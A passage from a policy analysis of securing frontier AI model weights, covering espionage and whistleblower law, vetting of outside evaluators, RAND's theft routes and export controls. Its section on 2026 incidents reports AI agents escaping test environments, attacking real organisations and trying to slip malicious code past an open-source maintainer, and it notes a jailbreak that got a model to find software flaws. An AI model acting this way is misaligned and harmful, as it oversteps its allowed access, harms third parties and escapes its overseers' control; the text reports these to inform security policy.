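Extending the idea from bombs to models in general would be difficult because a developer often doesn't know what a model can do until after training and testing it, whereas a physicist can usually tell that she is working on a weapon design. Suppose the law made weights secret once a model could carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. An engineer copies a checkpoint to an ordinary server on Tuesday, and on Friday an evaluator finds that the model can carry out that kind of attack. Nobody could have told the engineer on Tuesday that he was committing a crime. It would be fairer for secrecy to begin when the developer receives a formal notice. The NSA director's decision that a model is covered under Executive Order 14409 could serve as that notice if Congress made the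 framework compulsory.

Preventing the spread of frontier models would also depend more on secrecy than preventing the spread of nuclear weapons did. A country that obtains a weapon design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which other laws control, whereas someone with stolen weights needs only enough chips to run them.

Mark and Scher doubted that the government could meet the test for prior restraint on AI research, because by September 2025 nobody had demonstrated real destruction by an AI system. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence than they had, though it was far less destructive than a hydrogen bomb would be. An order against publishing a weights file would probably be easier to defend than one against publishing a paper, if courts accept that weights aren't speech.

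### British law

The United Kingdom deals with spies and leakers in separate statutes. The National Security Act 2023, which replaced the older espionage laws, sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for obtaining or disclosing "protected information" for a purpose that the person knows, or ought to know, is prejudicial to the safety or interests of the country. Information is protected if somebody restricts access to it to protect those interests, or if it would be reasonable to expect them to. The government doesn't have to own or classify the information, so a company's weights could qualify. This makes the British law better suited to model weights than any law in the American table. A second offence covers trade secrets. It has a maximum sentence of 14 years and doesn't require proof of a prejudicial purpose.

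Both offences require a link to a foreign power, so they don't normally cover an ordinary newspaper source. But the link can include financial help from a foreign government, and the Act makes no exception for allies. On a literal reading, an evaluator whose project had Canadian government money might be at risk if she disclosed a developer's trade secrets to the press. The Attorney General must approve any prosecution and would presumably refuse this one, but the evaluator's lawyer might still advise her to say nothing.

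Leaks without a foreign link come under the Official Secrets Act 1989. It applies mainly to government staff and contractors, so it would cover AISI's employees and an outside research group that AISI had hired. In most cases the prosecution must show that the disclosure was damaging, for example because it harmed defence or made crimes more likely. Members of the intelligence services commit an offence by disclosing anything about their work, even if the disclosure does no damage, and so do people formally notified that this rule covers their work. The Congressional Research Service notes that American commentators often describe the Act as broader than US law. However, its maximum sentence is two years.

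### The two evaluators

The seller and the whistleblower would fare as follows:

| Law | Selling the weights | Telling the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Section 793 | Up to 10 years, if weights are defence information | Up to 10 years, if the test result is defence information |
| Section 794 | Up to life or death, on the same condition | Unlikely to apply without a foreign recipient |
| Section 798 | Up to 10 years, if the weights are classified and concern codes or communications intelligence | Up to 10 years, if the result is and does |
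| Section 1924 | Up to 5 years, if she works for the government and took classified weights | Nothing, because she took no documents |
| Atomic Energy Act | Up to life, if the weights contain Restricted Data | A fine or up to 10 years, but only if she reveals Restricted Data |
| National Security Act 2023 | Up to life | Nothing without a link to a foreign power |
| Official Secrets Act 1989 | Up to 2 years, if she works for the government | Up to 2 years, if she works for the government and the disclosure is damaging |

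If the developer works alone and the government has classified nothing, most of the American entries do not apply to either woman. The seller would still face trade secret law, which the developer can already use and which makes economic espionage a federal crime. The whistleblower would have broken her confidentiality agreement.

Bringing weights and evaluations under the Espionage Act would change the whistleblower's position most. Under section 793, she would face the same maximum sentence as someone who gave the weights file itself to a person not entitled to have it. Her motive wouldn't be a defence, since she acted wilfully and had reason to believe that a foreign state could use the information. If the reporter were a foreign citizen, section 794 might also apply, though prosecutors would have to prove that the whistleblower intended the information to help another country or had reason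 to believe it would.

Samuel Morison's case shows that the Espionage Act can reach people who leak to the press. Morison, a civilian analyst for the US Navy, gave a British magazine, *Jane's Defence Weekly*, classified satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction. He received a two-year sentence. He argued that Congress had written the Act for spies, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1988, reasoning that section 794 already dealt with classic spying and that section 793 therefore covered something wider. President Clinton later pardoned him. The Congressional Research Service reports that the government has since used the Act against other people who said they wanted to inform the public.

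Congress could avoid this by making it an offence to transfer, without authority, model weights, the keys to decrypt them or enough of either to rebuild the model. The offence would not cover test results. A whistleblower can tell a newspaper that a model is dangerous without handing over its weights, whereas the document that proves wrongdoing is often itself the secret. Working instructions for an attack are a harder case and would need a separate offence with a lower maximum penalty.

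### Reporting a danger lawfully

An evaluator who has seen classified information can report some concerns without breaking the law. Intelligence agency employees and contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who passes it to the intelligence committees of Congress. But the concern must be about an intelligence activity, and a company's plan to release an unsafe model generally isn't one.

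Giving information directly to Congress carries less legal risk under some statutes than others. Section 1924 exempts anyone who gives documents to Congress. Section 798 exempts information given to a congressional committee "upon lawful demand", so an evaluator is protected only after a committee demands the information. Section 793 has no such exemption.

The defence company Northrop Grumman's form for people leaving classified work lists three whistleblower laws beside the espionage offences. Those three protect federal employees and members of the armed forces. Other laws protect many contractors' staff from retaliation, including the loss of a clearance in some cases, but they don't prevent prosecution. None of these laws covers disclosing classified information to a newspaper.

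Outside the classified world, California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects some developers' employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. It covers employees whose job is to assess such risks, but not outside evaluators, since they aren't the developer's employees. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would extend protection to independent contractors, but it might still leave out an evaluator whose research group holds the contract with the developer. British employment law protects workers who disclose dangers to health and safety, but not if the disclosure is itself a crime.

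Some people want a defence for disclosures to the public. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler proposed one in 2014 for American leakers who reasonably believe they are exposing serious wrongdoing and take care to limit the harm. In the UK, the House of Lords ruled in 2002 that David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, could not use a public interest defence under the 1989 Act, partly because he could have raised his concerns with officials first. In 2020, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended a public interest defence and an independent commissioner to receive complaints. Parliament left the defence out of the 2023 Act.

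The usual objection to a public interest defence is that a leaker doesn't have all the relevant information and may do damage that no jury can undo. This objection is serious for military plans but weaker for an evaluator reporting that a model failed a test, since the evaluator may understand the result better than anyone in government. Canada already has such a defence, which normally requires the person to try official channels first. It applies to disclosing crimes by people acting for the government, so the evaluator would need a wider version that also covers serious dangers from private companies.

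### Whether long sentences deter

Evidence on deterrence comes mostly from ordinary crime. In a 2014 review of American imprisonment, the National Research Council found that making long sentences longer has at best a modest deterrent effect. Criminologists generally find that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the length of the sentence.

Nobody can properly test whether criminal penalties deter espionage, because there are few known cases and no count of the spies who were never caught or the people who decided against it. The anecdotes aren't encouraging. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI both spied for Moscow for years despite the risk of life in prison, the sentence both eventually received. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's NSA documents in the same week that Chelsea Manning's trial for leaking classified files opened.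 These cases don't show that penalties are useless, since there might have been many more without them.

Prosecutions are also rarer than the statutes suggest. Mark and Scher explain that officials often settle for disciplinary action because a trial can confirm a leak or expose further secrets. They cite Ben-Ami Kadish, an American who passed about 150 documents to Israel, some containing Restricted Data. Prosecutors never used the Atomic Energy Act against him. In his eighties, he pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and paid a $50,000 fine.

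Theft of model weights might be easier to prosecute than a leak of classified information, because prosecutors could prove that two files match by comparing short digital fingerprints, without showing the jury anything secret. Detection would probably depend more on the developer's logs than on the criminal code, and punishment would depend on the thief staying where prosecutors could reach them. A whistleblower has more reason to fear a ten-year maximum sentence than someone who steals weights to sell them. She probably has a job and a home near the lab, and her leak becomes public when a newspaper reports it, while the seller can arrange to be in another country before anyone notices the theft.

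## How much protection vetting evaluators would add

Prosecutors may never catch a thief who plans to be abroad by the time anyone notices, so it is better to keep her away from the weights, as vetting is supposed to do. How much vetting outside evaluators would help depends on how well it identifies such people and how much of the risk comes from evaluators.

### The case for vetting

The strongest argument for clearances is that attackers may recruit insiders. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes the organisations that SL5 has to stop as having upwards of 1,000 people, including hackers, recruiters of spies and specialists in tampering with hardware. These organisations try several things at once, so the recruiters may be looking for help at every level of the company while the hackers work on its network.

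Recruiting an insider can be cheap. RAND cites the 2023 arrest of two US Navy sailors accused of sending military information to China for money. One of them, Wenheng Zhao, had a security clearance and took just under $15,000. For comparison, RAND uses $500,000 as an illustrative price for a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser, though a state that already owns such a flaw pays far less to use it again. An insider also already has a working password and a good reason to be in the building.

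The recruit doesn't need to know whom she is helping. RAND notes that a spy can pose as anyone and choose a story that fits the target's beliefs. For someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast, the spy might pose as a campaigner trying to slow it down. Some evaluators chose their work because they hold that view, and those who would refuse a bribe might still listen to someone who seems to share it.

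One defence against recruitment is to give fewer people access. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a developer cuts that number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unjustified or impossible. If a developer does cut that far, each evaluator it lets in noticeably increases the number of people with access, and it would be odd to vet everyone except the evaluators.

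### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND lists 38 routes by which an attacker might get at the weights, in nine categories. Most of them work without a disloyal insider:

| Category | Routes | Where a person with access comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Not needed; attackers exploit flaws in software |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | A loyal person may be tricked into giving up a password |
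| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Seldom needed; most routes use flaws or hidden back doors |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Someone makes a mistake, such as leaving a spare copy on a weak server |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Seldom needed; some work through ordinary queries to the model |
| Unexpected access to data or networks | 3 | An insider can help, for example by carrying in a USB drive |
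| Physical access | 7 | An insider can open a door, but a burglar can break it |
| Supply chain | 3 | The weak point may be a supplier's product or staff |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Three routes use individuals and two use the organisation |

Vetting individuals is directly relevant to only three routes, all in the last category: bribery or persuasion, extortion, and placing a trained agent as a job candidate. The two organisational routes are leverage over the organisation, for instance through an investment or a grant, and access that its own leaders approve. A review of ownership and funding, like the one for a facility clearance, might reveal the leverage.

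The three routes out of 38 could account for more or less than 8% of the risk, because the routes aren't equally likely. A disloyal insider can also help with many of the other routes by plugging in a device or telling hackers which server to attack. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk across many of the categories.

RAND warns that extra security against one category of attack does not compensate for gaps in another. A developer could clear all its staff and still lose the weights through an old copy on a badly configured server.

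Trustworthy people also make mistakes, and RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people who mean no harm. Many Secret and Top Secret networks, whose users all have clearances, have no connection to the internet, and their operators run automated tests to confirm this. One expert told RAND that unintended communication still happened about 300 times a year.

### What RAND asks of staff

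RAND's recommended measures for personnel become more demanding with each security level:

| Level | Main personnel measures added |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Basic security training for new employees |
| SL2 | Regular training for everyone; drills to find people who ignore the rules; monitoring software for network access |
| SL3 | An insider threat programme; a way to report security risks; telling staff that the company monitors their use of the weights |
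| SL4 | An advanced insider threat programme; occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| SL5 | Personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |

RAND's summary doesn't list background checks on staff separately, though an insider threat programme would normally include them. At SL4, RAND lists vetting for investors and others in positions of influence. At SL5, it calls for protection equivalent to what the government gives Top Secret compartmented information, which would be hard to claim without something like a clearance.

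RAND says much more about limiting what insiders can do than about vetting them. From SL3, sensitive actions may need approval from more than one person, and at SL5 nobody gets unsupervised physical access. A developer could apply these rules to an evaluator on her first day, without waiting for a background investigation.

### Americans who spied

The Defense Department's personnel security research centre has kept a record of Americans who spied against their country. Katherine Herbig's 2008 study for the centre, *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, covers 173 people between 1947 and 2007. Her 2017 update covers 209 people between 1947 and 2015.

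In the 2008 study, 37% of those who began spying after 1990 had no clearance, so most had passed the government's checks. This doesn't show that cleared people are less trustworthy than everyone else, because they also have more secrets to sell.

Two thirds of the post-1990 spies volunteered, and 80% received no payment. Money was the most common motive in the 1980s, but later spies more often acted out of divided loyalties, usually an attachment to another country or cause. Credit checks do little to identify people who would spy without payment.

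Few of the cleared spies seem to have taken their jobs in order to spy. Project Slammer, a study by the American intelligence agencies, interviewed convicted spies and found that they had typically turned to espionage after some years in the job, often during a personal crisis, so their original investigators may have judged them correctly. This is the main argument for continuous vetting, and it means that a clean file from five years ago is much weaker evidence than a recent one.

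Later checks only help if somebody acts on them. Aldrich Ames paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a CIA salary of less than $70,000, a clear sign of unexplained wealth. He also passed two polygraph tests while spying, and the CIA took nine years to catch him.

Ana Montes was an exception to the usual pattern because she agreed to help Cuba before joining the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. Cuba had recruited her through her opposition to American policy in Central America. She passed her vetting, and later a polygraph, and spied until her arrest in 2001.

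Evaluators on short projects have less time to change sides than an employee who stays for ten years, so a recent check should work fairly well for them. But they may be more attractive to an intelligence service seeking a placement like Montes's. RAND describes placing a candidate as costly because the service has to train someone and build up their career. An agent in a respected evaluation group might visit several developers, which would spread that cost.

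### Snowden and Teixeira

Edward Snowden had a Top Secret clearance and worked for a contractor as a systems administrator at the NSA. A private company reinvestigated him for the government in 2011. According to press accounts of a later official review, the company failed to check his account of an earlier security violation and interviewed hardly anyone except his mother and girlfriend.

A more thorough investigator might have found a reason for concern about Snowden, but could easily have found nothing. He had no large debts, and no one has proved that he had a foreign handler. He objected to the surveillance programmes he saw at work, and as an administrator he could copy files that other people could only read.

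Anne Neuberger, who became the NSA's chief risk officer after the leak, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to recognise trusted insiders as a real threat. It began requiring two authorised people to approve decisions about sensitive data and high-risk tasks. It also watched staff for unusual behaviour and ran independent audits. The agency made these changes on the assumption that some disloyal people will pass vetting.

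The investigators did less well in the case of Jack Teixeira, a young member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He received a Top Secret clearance even though he had alarmed classmates at school by talking about guns and petrol bombs, and the local police had refused him a firearms licence. From 2022 he shared classified material, much of it on the war in Ukraine, with friends on the chat service Discord. He was showing off, and no foreign government had recruited him.

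Teixeira's unit had several chances to stop him. He maintained computer systems, a job that didn't require him to read intelligence reports. The Air Force's inspector general reported in 2023 that some of his supervisors knew of as many as four occasions when he had looked at intelligence without needing to or otherwise behaved suspiciously, and that some deliberately didn't tell security officials everything they knew. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024.

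For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent would be an evaluator assigned to test refusals who keeps opening checkpoint directories. The logs would show this on the first day, but someone would still have to read them and be willing to confront a guest whom senior management had invited.

### The theft of the vetting files

Vetting also creates sensitive records that need protection. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then handled most federal background investigations, announced that hackers had stolen the investigation records of 21.5 million people. About 1.8 million of them had not applied for an investigation themselves and were mostly applicants' spouses and partners. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints, which, unlike passwords, people cannot change.

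RAND attributes the theft to a group based in China and says the group got in with a credential stolen from a subcontractor. The stolen files included completed SF-86 forms, which are close to ideal for recruiting spies because they show who has access, who needs money and whose family lives within the recruiter's reach.

The private version of the form in the draft SL5 standard would create a smaller collection of such files at each developer. An evaluator who worked with five developers would have her secrets on five sets of servers, none of which is likely to be as well protected as a weight enclave. A thief would gain less from twenty files than from 21.5 million, but each of the twenty would describe someone with access to a frontier model.

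The risk is easy to reduce. One organisation could hold the vetting files, tell developers only whether a person had passed, and delete most of the details after the decision. A developer that runs its own checks could at least keep the answers off its ordinary personnel system.

### The missing comparison

All these cases are failures of vetting, because its successes can't be observed. If the government turns down 1,000 applicants and one of them would have become a spy, nobody will ever find out. Other people never apply because they expect to fail. Some failures are also missing, since some spies with clearances have presumably never been caught.

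The government will not run the experiment needed to properly measure the effect of vetting. It would have to give clearances to a random selection of people who had failed the checks, and then wait twenty years.

The known cases are at least rare. Herbig's count of 209 spies over 69 years comes to about three a year, and roughly four million Americans were eligible for access to classified information in recent years. That is less than one known spy per million cleared people per year. The rate could be this low because vetting works, because very few people would betray their country anyway, or because the authorities catch only a small fraction of those who do.

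### Five hundred staff and twenty evaluators

Nobody can measure how much vetting helps, but we can estimate how much it could help. Suppose 500 employees have access to the weights, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of betraying the developer in a given year. The chance that all of them stay loyal that year is 0.999^500, or 60.6%, so the chance of at least one betrayal is 39.4%.

Now the developer lets in 20 outside evaluators with the same 0.1% chance, and we assume, generously, that vetting halves the rate for anyone who goes through it. The last column repeats the calculation for a developer that has cut its own list to 30 people:

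| Who has access and who is vetted | With 500 staff | With 30 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only, nobody vetted | 39.4% | 3.0% |
| Staff and 20 evaluators, nobody vetted | 40.6% | 4.9% |
| Only the evaluators vetted | 40.0% | 3.9% |
| Only the staff vetted | 23.7% | 3.4% |
| Everyone vetted | 22.9% | 2.5% |

For a developer with 500 staff, vetting the evaluators lowers the risk by only about half a percentage point. Even catching every disloyal evaluator would only bring it back to 39.4%. Vetting the staff lowers it by almost 17 points, so a developer that required clearances for its evaluators but not its staff would leave the larger source of risk unaddressed.

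The 0.1% betrayal rate is invented and is more than a thousand times the known rate among cleared Americans. A lower rate would shrink every number in the table but barely change the comparison, because 20 of the 520 people would still account for less than 4% of the expected betrayals.

The benefit of vetting evaluators depends heavily on how many staff have access. If only 30 employees do, evaluators make up 40% of the people with access. If the developer has already vetted those 30, the unvetted evaluators account for more than half of the remaining risk. The case for vetting evaluators therefore gets stronger as a developer follows RAND's other advice, and it is weakest at a company where hundreds of unvetted people can reach the weights.

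Keeping the list short may not be hard. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, told AI Frontiers that most work at the labs doesn't require direct read access to a frontier model's full weights, and that the SL5 restrictions would affect only small groups.

### What the calculation leaves out

The biggest simplification in a head count is that it treats everyone as having the same access. An evaluator who can only send prompts has no practical way to take the weights, whatever her loyalties, while a single custodian might be able to take all of them. The British defence think tank RUSI consulted 39 experts on the risks of third-party evaluation, and RUSI (2026) arranged the results in a matrix of access and risk, which for most purposes is more useful than a head count.

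Attackers might also target evaluators more if they thought them easier to recruit than employees, which might make the evaluators' rate ten times as high, at 1% a year. The risk with 500 staff would then be 50.4%, and halving the evaluators' rate would bring it down to 45.1%, a real gain. If a developer had intelligence that spies were approaching evaluators, it would be right to insist on vetting them. There's no public evidence of such a campaign so far.

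The calculation assumes evaluators have access for a whole year, but Transluce's project at OpenAI lasts six weeks. If the risk of betrayal rises in proportion to time, 20 evaluators on a six-week visit would raise the total risk only from 39.4% to 39.5%. This adjustment applies only to people who might change sides during their stay, because an agent placed by a foreign service would make sure to act within the six weeks.

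Finally, an insider who tries to steal the weights may fail. Suppose the developer's other defences, such as limits on how fast data can leave, stop nine out of ten attempts by insiders. With 500 staff and 20 evaluators, all unvetted, those defences would cut the yearly chance of losing the weights from 40.6% to 5.1%. Vetting everyone as well would halve that to 2.6%.

Requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights could add even more protection than vetting. If each of two colleagues has an independent 0.1% chance of being disloyal, the chance that both are is one in a million. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a spy can recruit two colleagues who are friends. One disloyal colleague can also fool another who has many requests to review and approves them without reading them. The rule also doesn't stop copying that bypasses the approval system. Even so, a developer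 that could adopt only one of the two measures for its evaluators should probably choose the two-person rule over vetting.

### The incidents of 2026

The evaluations that went wrong in public in 2026 did so because of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, and because of weaknesses in the test environments. None of these failures involved disloyal evaluators.

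According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. A private firm, Irregular, provided the test environment, which was supposed to be sealed off from the internet but wasn't because of a configuration error. OpenAI's models got out in a similar way during an Irregular test.

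SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* distinguishes these errors from the July attack on Hugging Face, in which agents escaped OpenAI's own isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

In August, AISI disclosed an incident of its own. It said it had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most the models could do. In a small number of runs, the agents went after real targets. They tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and persuade its maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI said the incident caused no real-world harm.

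Giving everyone involved a Top Secret clearance would not have fixed the configuration error or closed the internet connection. Accrediting the test environment, as governments accredit rooms for classified work, would address these failures more directly. The SC Media commentary suggests keeping records like those companies keep when they change a live system, showing which version ran, with which settings, and who approved it. An evaluator who later finds a fault can then tell which tests it affected.

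AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before it would resume them. On 1 October it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations in real time, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. None of these changes concerns who may work at AISI. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence, supported the work, which AISI described as a first phase after which it could resume most of its evaluations.

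AI agents will pose a greater risk as evaluators get more direct access to the weights. An agent that an evaluator runs inside a weight enclave may be able to use whatever access she has, and it might copy the weights out as a step towards some other goal, without any person intending it. Vetting the evaluator would not prevent this, but a strict limit on outgoing data would work against the agent just as it works against a spy.

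## Who would be excluded: foreign nationals, academics and small groups

A government or developer has to weigh the protection that vetting adds against the evaluators it would lose. Investigators may find problems with a few of them, but many more would be excluded before any investigation because of their nationality, their university's policies or the size of their employer.

### Citizens only

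Under *Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995), only US citizens can hold a security clearance, which excludes permanent residents however long they have lived in the country. Naturalised citizens qualify on the same terms as people born in the US, although adjudicators still consider their relatives abroad under the guideline on foreign influence.

The order's main exception, now called a limited access authorization, lets an agency with compelling reasons give a foreign national with special expertise access to classified information for a specific project. That person may see only what the US government would release to their country of citizenship, and investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of their life.

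The contractor rules in the eCFR are stricter. They allow the authorization only in "rare circumstances," when a contract urgently needs unusual skills and no citizen who has or could get a clearance is readily available. The authorization never covers Top Secret information, Restricted Data or intelligence. Non-citizens also can't start work on temporary eligibility, though many citizens do.

DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* describes how an employer applies for a foreign national to see classified information. Before applying, the employer needs either an export licence or a written decision that the information may go to the person's country. It also needs a senior official's endorsement and an approved plan for controlling what the person sees. The foreign national then undergoes the investigation used for Top Secret clearance, even though the authorization covers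 nothing above Secret. DCSA cancels the authorization when the project ends.

An Indian biologist with a green card could in principle go through this process for one classified evaluation. But the evaluation would probably be over before she finished the paperwork, and she would have to start again for the next one.

None of these rules applies to weights that nobody has classified. But a developer that asked evaluators to hold a government clearance would bring in the citizenship rule, perhaps without meaning to. It could leave the rule out if it designed its own vetting.

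### When nationality matters without classification

Export law can bar foreign nationals from seeing even unclassified material. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled technology to a French colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to France, known as a deemed export. Showing her the technology requires a licence if sending it to France would.

The law draws the line in a different place from the clearance system. Permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign persons under the export rules, so they need no licence:

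| Evaluator | US security clearance | Licence to see controlled technology |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen, by birth or naturalisation | Possible | Not needed |
| Permanent resident, refugee or person with asylum | Limited access authorization only | Not needed |
| British citizen on a work visa | Limited access authorization only | Sometimes needed, with exceptions for partner countries |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Limited access authorization in theory | Often needed, and refused as a matter of policy for military technical data |

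Export controls may affect an evaluator even if the model itself is uncontrolled. Just Security points out that testing a model's chemical or cyber capabilities can give the tester controlled information. Nobody can be sure beforehand whether an answer will fall under the ordinary export rules or the stricter ones for military technology, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Just Security suggests that developers may therefore have to exclude Chinese nationals from tests designed to draw out weapons knowledge, while letting them use the model for other work.

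Aerospace and chipmaking companies manage deemed exports with technology control plans, which are written rules on who may see what. The Commerce Department looks for physical and computer security, screening, training and regular self-checks in these plans. Just Security recommends adapting them for AI by logging users' prompts and the model's answers, since a log of opened files would miss information the model generates on demand.

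A plan doesn't remove the need for a licence. Each application covers one person, and the employer must keep that person away from the controlled work until the government decides. A developer might accept that delay for an engineer it expects to employ for ten years, but probably not for an evaluator coming for six weeks.

### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026 the Commerce Department interpreted these rules very broadly. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected partners doing defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and their report reached the government.

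Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 12 June. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, explicitly including deemed exports, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the requirement covered the company's own foreign employees.

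*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time.

The letter surprised lawyers. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, says that the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. One of the letter's legal grounds concerned military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the licence requirement also applied to Canadians, and a customer with employees in Canada sued.

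On 26 June the department sent a second letter exempting a list of trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. Reddie (2026) reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure that Fable was in "alignment" with US interests.

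Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same flaws and that the reported method never exposed the abilities that make Mythos dangerous. The company has an interest in saying so, but the government hasn't published a competing account.

The exemption of 26 June may be the most useful part of this episode for outside evaluators, because it shows that the government can approve an organisation and give its foreign staff access along with everyone else. But an evaluator had to be on the list to benefit, and the first letter shows that it could lose access with little warning. A London research group halfway through a test on 12 June would have lost the model that evening, however well it had vetted its staff.

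### How many people would be left

Good data on evaluators' citizenship doesn't exist. People usually quote a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to Just Security's report of that figure, about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023.

The 70% includes naturalised citizens and even Americans who studied abroad, so it isn't the share of non-citizens. Roughly half of all immigrants in the United States have become citizens, but the share among immigrant AI researchers may well be lower, because many of them arrived recently. A permanent resident normally waits five years before applying for citizenship, and Indian and Chinese workers can wait many years for permanent residence itself.

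Figures for new graduates come closer to measuring citizenship. According to the National Science Foundation's annual survey, people on temporary visas have recently earned around 60% of American doctorates in computer science. Most stay to work, and some will later become citizens. A citizenship rule would therefore exclude younger researchers more heavily than older ones, and small evaluation groups tend to hire younger people.

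By a rough estimate, 48 to 65 of every 100 qualified evaluators in the United States are citizens. This assumes that the evaluators resemble the leading researchers, so 30 were born and educated there and are citizens, and that between a quarter and a half of the other 70 are citizens too.

Some of those would refuse to apply. They would have to list their debts and foreign friends for the government, and perhaps submit later papers for review. The estimate assumes that between 50% and 80% would be willing. For a thirty-day test, hardly anyone could finish the process in time, so it counts only people who already have a clearance, assumed to be 10% to 30% of those willing. The last row shows what happens if everybody has a year's notice and 80% to 95% get through:

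| Evaluators remaining | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 100 | 100 |
| US citizens | 48 | 65 |
| Willing to apply | 24 | 52 |
| Cleared in time for a thirty-day test | 2 | 16 |
| Cleared with a year's notice | 19 | 49 |

Only the citizenship row is based on data, and only loosely. The other percentages are guesses, and readers can substitute their own. Across most of the plausible range, the delay lowers the figures more than the citizenship rule does. Dropping the citizenship rule would raise the thirty-day figures only to between 5 and 24, while keeping the rule but giving a year's notice would raise them to between 19 and 49. Doing both would raise them to between 40 and 76.

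The table makes the clearance model look better than it is, in two ways. It leaves out everyone who works abroad, including most of the staff of the British AISI. It also treats the 16 people left as a random sample of the 100, although people with clearances have mostly worked in defence and cybersecurity. The 16 might include a dozen specialists in network attacks and nobody who can interpret a model's activations.

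### Why universities would struggle

An American professor who is willing to get a clearance may still be unable to use it on campus, because many leading universities keep classified research elsewhere. MIT does its classified work at Lincoln Laboratory, a separate site, and Johns Hopkins has its Applied Physics Laboratory. With narrow exceptions, Stanford's openness policy prohibits secret research and projects that exclude people because of their citizenship.

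These policies protect students above all. A doctoral student has to publish a thesis, and needs papers to find a job. If she spends two years studying a model and its developer won't let her describe the results, she may have nothing to publish. Her supervisor has tenure and can take on a secret project without risking his job, but he probably relies on students to do much of the work, and many of them will be on visas.

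Federal policy has supported this openness since the Cold War. In the early 1980s officials worried that the Soviet Union was gaining military technology from American campuses. A National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson reported in 1982 that open scientific communication accounted for very little of the loss. President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in 1985, covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Under the directive, these results should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and the government should use classification if it must control federally funded work of this kind.

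Under the directive, officials choose between classifying research and leaving it open. Access to weights would usually fall between the two, because the developer demands secrecy but the government has classified nothing. The directive doesn't forbid this arrangement. It distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research, so a company can impose any terms a university will accept.

Those terms can affect the university's position under export law, because the Commerce Department's rules exempt the results of fundamental research only if the researchers are free to publish them. A sponsor may check a draft for its own proprietary information without affecting the exemption. But a developer could reasonably want the right to remove anything that might help an attacker, and granting it would probably lose the university the exemption. The university would then have to find out whether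 the results were controlled before it let a foreign student see them. The exemption also covers only the results of the research. If the weights a developer supplied were controlled technology, they would still be controlled in the professor's laboratory.

A professor can avoid some of these restrictions by working as a consultant on the developer's premises in the summer. This suits an established researcher with a narrow question, but it doesn't train his students, and it leaves his university without an independent group that could repeat the test.

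Developers can do more for academics by giving them an older model, or one trained specially for research. Students could learn to study its weights without having access to anything worth stealing. They could publish freely and develop tools, which a smaller vetted team could then run on the newest model. But a tool that detects deception in a weak model may not work on a stronger one, and the students would have to rely on the vetted team to tell them whether it does.

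### Small groups

Small groups face the same rules as large contractors, with fewer people and less money to deal with them. They need a sponsor, a review of foreign ownership and three cleared officials before they can start.

The rules also keep small groups from preparing in advance. The contractor regulations in the eCFR forbid employers from requesting clearances to build a "cache of cleared employees". A large defence company doesn't need a cache, because it has hundreds of people with clearances from other contracts and can move one of them to an AI evaluation. A five-person group has to win the work first and then wait for clearances. The same rule would hinder a standing pool of cleared evaluators, so the government would have to change it or give the pool's members continuing classified work.

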